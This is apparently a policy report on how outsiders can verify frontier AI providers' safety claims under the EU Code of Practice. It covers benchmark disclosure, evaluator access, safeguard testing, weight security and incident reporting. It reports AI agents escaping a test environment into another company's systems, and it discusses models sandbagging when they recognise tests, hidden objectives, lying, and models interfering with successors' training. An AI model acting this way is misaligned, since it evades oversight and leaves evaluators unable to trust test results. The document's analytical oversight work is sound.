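A score means little without some facts about the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned these facts into a checklist for published tests of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. Among other things, a reader should learn:

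- which threat the test is relevant to, and what score would count as worrying;
- how many questions it has, how the testers scored them, and what a typical question looks like;
- which exact version of the model they tested, with which safeguards on, and how they elicited its abilities;
- how uncertain the score is, and how human experts did;
- what evidence would show that the provider's conclusion was wrong.

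If publishing a detail could help someone build a weapon, the provider can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's confirmation instead.

Suppose the model in our example answered 20 of 33 questions correctly, or 61%. With so few questions, the 95% margin of error is about 17 points, so the provider couldn't use the result to rule out a true score of 70%. If human experts average 40% on the same questions, a reader should find 61% alarming even if the provider's older model scored 58%.

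Companies often omit these facts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any single test, and Google at most 5 of 19. All three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria. None printed an example question, fully described how it elicited the model's capabilities, or stated concretely what would overturn its conclusions.

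Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. (The human score on one test came from a harder version, so the comparison isn't exact.)

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, the checklist they used to grade the companies, and the companies had written their reports before STREAM existed. To limit bias, two of the researchers scored most tests separately, all three discussed the disagreements, and they invited the companies to object.

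*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether readers could tell which model a published safety result described. Seven of the nine providers in the sample published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could also call. Even Anthropic reported some dangerous-capability results as the highest score across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

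None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their queries was the one in the safety report. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 used the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while customers could request a version called gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI didn't explain how these names matched. One researcher did all the scoring, and the other then audited the evidence for it.

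Outsiders can also try to judge elicitation from what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' practices with the Code's requirements and looked for details such as flexible limits on how much a model could write during cyber tests. In July 2026 the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with strong elicitation and OpenAI with strong external testing. Like the Transparency Index, such ratings partly reward disclosure, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little could score badly.

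### Running the test again

If an outsider repeats a test and gets a different score, the provider may have made a mistake, or the two may have tested different things.

They may not have tested the same model. DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name deepseek-chat in ten documented releases over 19 months. The company that hosts the model can also matter. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have.

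Safeguards cause a bigger difference. A provider may test a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without refusing, while customers get a version that refuses dangerous requests. If a customer asks 100 virology questions and gets 70 refusals, the low score doesn't show how many the model could answer without its safeguards. Someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards could still obtain those answers.

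Testers can disagree even when they use the same model and the same questions. According to the LessWrong post *I used safety benchmarks to test agentic scaffolding*, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave one model the same maths test in late 2024 and got different results. The institutes traced the differences to how their software read the answers and how much text it let the model write.

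The choice of hosting company can have an even larger effect. According to The Decoder, the research group Epoch AI ran the same science test on the model GLM-4.6 through 15 services. Accuracy ranged from around 80% to below 40%, because some services cut answers short, returned empty ones or passed on the wrong settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and act on the results) also has a huge effect on tasks with many steps.

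Results also depend on the computing budget. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts. Given ten independent attempts, it will solve the task at least once 40% of the time, and given 100 attempts, more than 99% of the time. Two testers could therefore correctly report 5% and 99% for the same model and task. For cyber offence, the higher figure may be more relevant, because an attacker can keep trying and can often tell when an attack has worked.

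According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a single score under one set of rules can't fully describe what a leading model can do. When a score stops rising with more computing power, the cause may be a time limit or a cap on the number of steps rather than the model's ability. A reader who sees a score level off needs to know whether the tester imposed such a limit.

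#### Different scores for DeepSeek V4 and o3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own figures indicated that it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but in CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The gap came largely from the choice of tests, and it doesn't mean that DeepSeek reported false scores. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs into other languages, V4 scored 44% and Opus 60%. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't look at the results and then pick the tests that made a Chinese model look bad.

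Some of the difference could also come from how CAISI ran its tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, CAISI says its scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and limit on text.

Outsiders can't repeat all of DeepSeek's tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, lists scores of 67% for V4 and 70% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on coding tasks drawn from the work of DeepSeek's own engineers. There were only 30 tasks, so the two models were one task apart.

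An earlier disagreement involved a test much closer to biological weapons. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had used an early form of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, the organisation that developed the test, later required models to pick every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, a nine-point rise that didn't appear in OpenAI's results. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it. But as Reed and colleagues point out, OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide differences between models.

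#### What outsiders can test for themselves

Outsiders can also design new tests. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted them into the Code's four risks and ran them on 18 models. They reworded each item in four ways and put it into a simulated work situation with some pressure to comply. Scores were 14 to 37 points lower when they counted a model's worst result on each item instead of its average.

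Part of this fall comes from requiring safe answers to all five versions of an item. A model that answered safely 80% of the time, whatever the wording, would average 80% but answer all five versions safely only 33% of the time. The lower number is still useful, since a person with bad intentions can also ask five times. The rewriting also added some error. When people checked a sample of the rewritten items, 17% no longer tested the original harm, and the problem was worst for harmful manipulation.

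Anyone can inspect this project's code and results, and extend the project without a provider's permission. But it mostly shows how models respond to harmful requests, and a model that refuses to help make a weapon may still contain the information needed to make one.

Outside researchers may also lack permission to test a model. Six of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms of use that restrict benchmarking, or ban competing uses so broadly that the ban might cover benchmarking. The Code's signatories promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators, but it is unclear whether that group includes a researcher who simply opened a customer account.

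### Independent evaluators and the exemptions

Customers can't switch off a model's safeguards, so the Code also relies on outsiders with deeper access. Appendix 3.5 requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to the testing its own staff do. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential information they need to see. The signatory must give them adequate access, information, time and computing power, and mustn't store or analyse their test runs without permission.

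"Independent" means the evaluator doesn't depend on the provider financially or take orders from it. The Code doesn't specify how much paid work would make an evaluator dependent. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, discloses whether it received funding, and refuses any payment that depends on the results. Readers can look for the same disclosures from other evaluators.

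A signatory can skip external evaluation for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on short tests of general and risk-specific ability, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, the signatory must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

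The exemption makes sense for a small, cheap version of a model that evaluators have already tested, since repeating the tests would waste their time. But a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full risk assessment, as long as the provider has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

An outsider can sometimes show that a provider used this exemption wrongly. A provider that advertises record scores in biology and programming can hardly argue that its model is no more capable than an old one. If both models are still available, a researcher can run the same tests on each. But the researcher may not know which reference model the provider chose, because the provider gives its justification in the Model Report.

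The exemption also means the provider doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report, or give evaluators special access for that risk after release. So outsiders may have the least evidence about the models that a provider has decided don't need outside testing.

The other exemption applies if the signatory searches early and promptly contacts the evaluators it identifies, but still can't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. Anyone could check the dates of such a call, and an evaluator who applied and never heard back would be a useful witness. But the signatory could instead search by private email, which outsiders wouldn't see.

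A provider could plausibly fail to find a qualified evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (August 2025) that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. The Forum represents AI companies, which benefit if regulators accept a shortage of evaluators as an excuse. An outsider could check whether qualified evaluators were testing rival models at the time, though this wouldn't show that they could have taken on another one.

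An outsider first has to know that the provider used an exemption. A provider that names no external evaluator may have relied on an exemption, hired someone confidentially or broken its commitment. The AI Office can tell which because the Model Report must explain why there was no external evaluator or, if there was one, why the provider chose them.

### What evaluators can conclude from their access

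The Code promises evaluators "adequate" access but leaves the details open. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the options into black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible words. With white-box access, they can inspect everything and fine-tune the model.

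Evaluators with black-box access can test a model with or without its safeguards, and this greatly affects what they can conclude. The table shows what they can infer if they fail to get dangerous help from the model.

| Access | What failure to get dangerous help suggests | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released model | Users who try about as hard will probably fail too | The safeguards may be hiding the ability |
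| Queries with safeguards removed | The model couldn't do the task with the prompts and tools the evaluators tried | Better elicitation might work, or the model may be holding back |
| Some internal access | As above, with more precise measurements and some chance of detecting hidden knowledge | The evaluators can't try to bring out the ability by retraining the model |
| Full internal access, including fine-tuning | The model failed even after training meant to bring out the ability | Another method, or more time, might still succeed |

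Internal access can change the result of an audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not.

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see. In one task, seeing inside the model determined whether the auditor could detect that a developer had secretly swapped the model's answer for its answer to a different input.

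In another task, the auditor had to detect lies by four large language models. It needed access to one internal layer, but deeper access added little. For kinds of lies it hadn't trained on, a larger auditor helped, but more access didn't always help. An evaluator who can't get full access may therefore make up for some of the missing access with more queries or computing power. But none of these tasks measured dangerous abilities, and the experiments on swapped answers used small models built for the purpose.

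Evaluators also need time. Under the Code, an appropriate period for most evaluations is at least 20 business days. But Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In that time, an evaluator can run tests it has already built, but it would struggle to design a new one, find out that a bug made the model look weak, and run everything again.

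Some evaluators have had much better terms. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit METR nonpublic information for a report on risks at leading AI companies, and let METR publish the report without their approval. The published version left out some supporting context, and METR didn't mark every omission. Readers could better judge such a report if evaluators stated whether the missing material affected their conclusions.

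Companies can also set much tighter terms. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. They could pursue only seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact nonpublic information from their report. Although this was an incident investigation, a provider could impose similar limits on a pre-release evaluation and still announce that outsiders had examined its model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on how such assessments should work or how to disclose their results.

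### When a model recognises the test

Evaluators also face the problem that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Goyal and colleagues describe models as becoming "eval-aware". The Code requires signatories to minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

A reassuring result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test and hidden an ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The test detects the ability in 90% of models that have it and never gives a false alarm. If the model passes, the evaluator's estimate should fall to about 1%. Now suppose that a model with the ability would recognise the test and hide the ability in half of the cases where the test would otherwise have detected it. The test then detects the ability only 45% of the time, and a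 pass should lower the estimate only to about 6%. In practice nobody knows how often a model hides an ability, so it is hard to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

A worrying test result is more reliable than a reassuring one when a model may know it is being tested. If a model produces a working cyberattack during a test, it has that ability whether or not it knew about the test. Tests of a model's inclinations are harder to interpret. A model that is honest with users throughout an evaluation may be honest in general, or may behave well only when it thinks evaluators are watching.

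Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, read the model's chain of thought for signs that it detected the test, or fine-tune it to perform the task as well as it can. Customers can do the first, but usually not the other two. Even an evaluator who reads every chain of thought can't be sure it includes everything that affected the model's answer.

### Establishing that a test was good enough

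It is usually easier to establish that a test took place than to establish that it was good enough. If a provider names an external evaluator, a journalist can ask that organisation whether it tested the model, when, and with what access. The evaluator has its own records, so the provider can't simply invent the test. Evaluators can also describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office, which can compare this with the provider's account. If only the provider's staff ran a test, the AI Office can examine transcripts, but outsiders mostly have to take the provider's word for it.

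To judge whether the test was good enough, a checker has to know what a better tester could have got the model to do, which sometimes becomes clear later. If a provider rules out that its model can give detailed weapons advice, and a month later researchers get such advice with a simple prompt, the provider probably didn't try hard enough. But if the researchers needed a technique that nobody knew at the time of release, the original test may have been reasonable. The provider must still update its Model Report if the discovery materially undermines its case for release.

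Researchers can look for such failures for years if a model's weights are public, but they can look for them in a closed model only until the provider withdraws it.

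## Checking mitigations and security

Companies sometimes release a model even though their tests couldn't rule out a dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The case for releasing such a model depends on the safeguards working and on nobody stealing a copy and removing them.

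Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by criteria it wrote itself. A checker therefore has to find out whether the provider kept to its criteria and whether the criteria are any good, because a provider that writes its own criteria can make them easy to meet.

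### Risk tiers that each provider sets

A signatory's Safety and Security Framework must include at least one risk tier above the model's current abilities, and the signatory must outline the safeguards and security it would need on reaching each tier. The signatory also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

The Code restricts the signatory's freedom somewhat by requiring a safety margin that accounts for weak tests, later improvements in the model and people getting around the safeguards. But it doesn't set a maximum risk, such as a yearly probability of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, so two signatories could make different choices about the same model and both follow the Code.

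### Two frameworks on biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both set a threshold for models that help people with little expertise make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI calls its threshold "High", and the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
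|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| What the model helps them do | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Minimum harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated |
| Help compared with what | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 |
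| What the company then does | Keeps protections at least as strong as its current ones, including filters on dangerous requests and security controls | Applies security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release |

A model could cross one threshold and not the other, even though the definitions look similar. A model that helped a chemistry graduate make a known poison that could kill a dozen people might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. The same could happen with a model that explained how to make a weapon but not how to use it.

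OpenAI's 2021 baseline also matters because, without a fixed date, a company could argue that its model adds little to the help people can already get from a rival's model. The rival could then argue the same about its next model, and the help available to a novice could keep growing without any single model crossing the threshold.

Anthropic has a second, higher threshold for new kinds of weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. For this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly level 4 of the five-level scale by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone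 because, if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

A checker could therefore find that Anthropic had kept all its promises but fallen short of the level the company itself recommends. OpenAI's framework also takes competitors into account. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the Code, each signatory has to justify the risks of its own model, so pointing to a worse competitor shouldn't be enough.

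These published policies may also differ from what the AI Office receives. Anthropic says it will use separate documents where the law requires more than its policy covers. A broken promise in the public policy is worth investigating, but it doesn't by itself prove a breach of the Code.

### Comparing the framework with the Model Report

An official who has both the Framework and the Model Report can find the tier the model reached and compare the safeguards the provider promised for that tier with those it reports. Suppose the provider promised to screen all answers about dangerous viruses, but reports that it screens only the answers in its own app. Business customers who connect their software directly to the model then get unscreened answers. The official can identify this broken promise without judging how well the screening works.

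The official can also compare the provider's forecasts with what happened. If the provider predicted in January that no model would pass its highest tier before 2029, but in September released one that did, its safety margins may need review.

Some promises are harder to check because the provider hasn't yet decided what to do. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not specified in April 2025 how it would respond to the "Critical" level, which is above "High". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. A checker would want to know whether OpenAI had written down its response by then, because a company that has to write its rules that quickly,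 with a product waiting for release, is under pressure to choose rules that are easy to meet.

Outsiders can compare a company's public framework with its system cards, but they will miss a lot. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses it found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. In one domain, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy required between a model and a dangerous threshold. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

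In the same October 2024 update, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate such a buffer with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but a company that relaxes a rule after breaking it will look better at the next compliance check even if it changes nothing else.

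Anthropic now commits to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its main procedures. It also publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It must have outsiders review the report's reasoning only if it has heavily redacted the report and the report covers a model that can automate AI research. A model could cross both weapons thresholds without triggering a review of the report's reasoning, although the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request one.

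### Criteria that change before a release

A provider can also meet its criteria by changing them just before a release. The Code requires a signatory to confirm its Framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, but signatories are also meant to update it as appropriate, and the Code doesn't clearly rule out a change during those two weeks. CSET was therefore too optimistic when it argued that providers can't adjust their risk tolerance when deciding whether to deploy a model because they define their risk tiers in advance.

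Anthropic made such a change on 14 May 2025, before the Code existed. Its policy required a set of protections called ASL-3 for models above certain thresholds. The security requirements already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders. It described the change as a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days after the change, it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released with ASL-3 protections.

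Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a general way around the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model. It added that only a few employees might be able to steal the model. But one could be enough, because if that employee published the weights, anyone could remove the safeguards.

The Code requires signatories to include insider threats when they decide which attackers to defend against. They must also record how and why they changed their Frameworks, with a version number and date. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most of its updates, so anyone can see which words changed. If a company publishes only the latest version, an outsider needs a saved copy of the old one to see the changes.

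The most useful check is to apply the old criteria to the new model. The timing matters little if the model meets both versions, but if it meets only the new one, the provider should explain why the old one was wrong. Anthropic also revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it launched Claude Fable 5. It said the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. The dates alone don't show that the launch prompted the change, but they are a good reason to compare the two versions.

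A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy to separate what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite defended it, arguing in part that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

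GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Version 3.0 also made Anthropic's policy harder to check. Outsiders could previously ask whether Anthropic had the required safeguards before it released a model, but now they often have to judge whether it has made a "strong argument" that the risk is low. The Risk Reports do give them more material for judging this.

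### Testing safeguards on the public product

Anyone with an account can test whether a released model refuses harmful requests. Suppose a provider says its model helps with fewer than 1% of requests for weapons advice. A tester writes 300 such requests, and the model refuses them all.

If the true failure rate were 1%, the model would refuse all 300 only about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. More generally, if a safeguard never fails in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

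A provider that claims a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support the claim. A rate this low matters for a widely used product. If people made a million harmful requests, they would get 100 harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 at a rate of 1%.

If the model fails once, the tester needs about 475 trials to support a failure rate below 1%, instead of the 300 needed with no failures. If the software that grades the answers misses half of the harmful ones, 300 apparently clean trials support only a rate below 2%. The tester should also avoid counting near-copies as separate trials. If the 300 requests are 30 requests in ten slightly different wordings each, and the model treats every wording alike, the tester has only shown that the rate is below about 10%.

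#### Attackers who adapt

Even 30,000 different requests may not show how well a safeguard resists a determined attacker. The 3/n rule assumes each trial is a random draw from the same pool of requests, but an attacker instead uses the result of each attempt to change the next.

Suppose that one in 100,000 of the requests a tester might write would expose a particular weakness. In 30,000 random trials, the tester would have about a 74% chance of missing it and could truthfully report no failures. An attacker who found it after a week of searching could reuse it and succeed almost every time. Anyone the attacker shared it with could do the same without searching, even though the failure rate for ordinary requests would still be one in 100,000.

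The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and signatories must test them under that pressure. A checker should ask how long skilled people tried to defeat a safeguard, what access they had, and whether any successful attack worked for one request or many. A checker can learn more about how a safeguard withstands determined attackers from a report that ten experts failed after 40 hours each than from a long list of refusals. But the checker still won't know what would happen after 80 hours, or with better experts.

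#### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute can often test safeguards harder than a customer can. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter praised the UK institute for hiring leading specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the UK institute has no regulation to enforce, so it relies on companies to cooperate for any access beyond what customers get.

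Suppose an institute's testers defeated the safeguards of one model in 20 minutes and those of its successor in 10 hours. The provider has made progress, since many casual users would give up long before then. But the new model isn't 30 times safer in every respect, because a criminal group that has spent months planning an attack can spare 10 hours.

The reader should then check which version the institute tested. The result may understate the public product's safety if the provider fixed the weakness before release, or overstate it if the provider later loosened its filters because they blocked too many biology students. The institute may also have had help that real attackers lack, such as a description of how the filters work. It can publish how much effort its testers needed and what share of harmful requests the model refused without revealing their methods.

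### Safeguards that customers can't see

A claim that a model always refuses weapons requests is easier to test than a claim about its training data, because one clear failure disproves it. But this advantage applies mainly to safeguards that customers can see. In 2024, Anthropic published plans for four layers of protection: limits on who gets access, filters that immediately block dangerous requests and answers, slower monitoring of past use, and a rapid response to newly discovered weaknesses. Customers can observe the filters, but if the model answers a harmful request, they can't tell whether the provider missed the exchange or flagged it for someone to review later.

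Monitoring can also interfere with outside testing. If a provider closes accounts after 50 suspicious requests, it may protect the public well, but a tester with an ordinary customer account will never finish 30,000 trials. A tester who wants to rely on the commitment in the Code not to retaliate against evaluators should first get the provider to confirm that it applies.

Officials could test a provider's monitoring the way airports test baggage screeners, by sending through forbidden items without warning the staff. They could make 200 harmful requests from ordinary-looking accounts, wait a week, and ask the provider for a list of everything it had flagged. If 150 were on the list, the provider caught about 75%, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. The provider would have to agree to the test without knowing the dates or the accounts.

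Outsiders know even less about how companies use models internally. Anthropic notes that internal tools can have fewer restrictions than public products, so outsiders can't infer much about what an employee could get from a model by measuring how often the public product refuses requests. Anthropic also worries that models used widely inside AI companies could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence of their own safety. Customers can't test for such interference. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than models it has already analysed, but outsiders have to trust it to make that decision.

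### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the provider's filters and monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing requests. The Code requires signatories to state which attackers they intend to keep out (their "Security Goal") and to choose protections to match. It lists some protections, such as keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypting the weights, checking the backgrounds of employees who can access them, and isolating models so that they can't copy themselves elsewhere. Signatories can use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

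As with the risk tiers, a provider can meet a security goal that is too low. If it aims only to keep out ordinary criminals, it may succeed and still lose the weights to a foreign intelligence service. The provider explains its goal in the Model Report, so the AI Office can judge whether it is high enough, but the public usually can't.

Outsiders can check one part of this duty, which is whether a model is exempt from it. A signatory doesn't have to follow the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. As with the exemption from external evaluation, a researcher who knew that a provider had used the security exemption could compare the two models to see whether it applied.

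For everything else, outsiders learn little unless the provider gives them access. They can look for an advertised bug bounty (a programme that pays people who report security flaws) and a secure way to report problems, both of which are on the Code's list. They can also examine the company's public websites, but a well-protected website is little evidence that the computers holding the weights are secure. The lack of reported thefts is not very reassuring either, because a thief can copy the weights while leaving the original in place, and has good reasons to keep quiet.

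#### Certificates and commissioned tests

Many companies offer security certificates or audit reports as evidence. A certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard, shows that an auditor found an organised system for managing information security. In a SOC 2 Type II report, common in the United States, an auditor describes whether selected controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The report can show, for instance, that the company removed former employees' access on time, which outsiders cannot check directly.

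Neither document shows that the weights are safe from a particular attacker. The reader should check which systems the audit covered, because a certificate for the customer service platform may not cover the research computers. A company can also say that it is "aligned with" a standard without having been audited.

A commissioned attack is a more direct test. The provider hires specialists to try to reach the weights, or a harmless file stored in the same place, and they report how far they got. If they succeed, the provider has a serious problem to fix. How much a failed attempt shows depends on how long they had, what the provider put off limits, and how they compare with the attackers in the Security Goal. For example, if two people fail after a week on the office network, that doesn't show that the company would withstand a government with hundreds of hackers.

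The Code requires signatories to test their own defences in this way as appropriate, but it asks for independent security reviews only if their internal expertise is inadequate. A provider with a strong security team could therefore decide it doesn't need an independent review. If it does get one, it includes any available report in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

#### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

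In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through business software made by other companies and reached meeting records, salary details and internal messages about advanced models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises both companies' accounts in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), drawing on the Washington Post.

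Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that Cathedral hadn't reached the model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, gives a different impression. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had cut off access the same day.

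Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, but the companies disagree about whether it stayed within the rules. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of them, not fully disclosing what it did, and exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Both have an interest in how the public sees the episode, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic needs customers to trust it.

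Anthropic had no reason to invent a break-in to its own systems, so its confirmation is good evidence that one happened. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post and said the researchers had found a significant problem. He said many companies struggle with outside software connected to their systems, but that Anthropic could have done better.

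A test of the public model would not have revealed the break-in, but the break-in doesn't prove that Anthropic failed to protect its weights. Cathedral's failure to break into Anthropic's own software is mildly reassuring, though a better-funded attacker might have kept trying for months. To find out whether someone could have moved from the sales tools to the weights, a checker would need Anthropic's access records and a map of how its systems connect. The AI Office would have good reason to ask for them, because Anthropic's policy lists central controls on third-party applications among the precautions against opportunistic theft of weights.

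## Checking incident reporting

When a provider files an incident report, the AI Office can read it, ask questions and compare it with what the victims say. When a provider files nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether there was no incident, the provider missed one, or it chose not to report one. Every model needs a training data summary, so anyone can list the missing ones, but nobody knows how many incident reports there should be. Outsiders can therefore detect a missing report only if someone other than the provider learns of the incident.

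In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reached real outside systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the episodes as the first test of how the EU would enforce its rules. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that it was still companies that decided how, when and what to report.

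### What providers must report, and by when

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". As of July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

The Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49), which the compliance guide Agent Liability EU summarises. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

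- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act doesn't specify how many days count as "undue delay", but Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice gives signatories a deadline for their initial report that depends on the harm.

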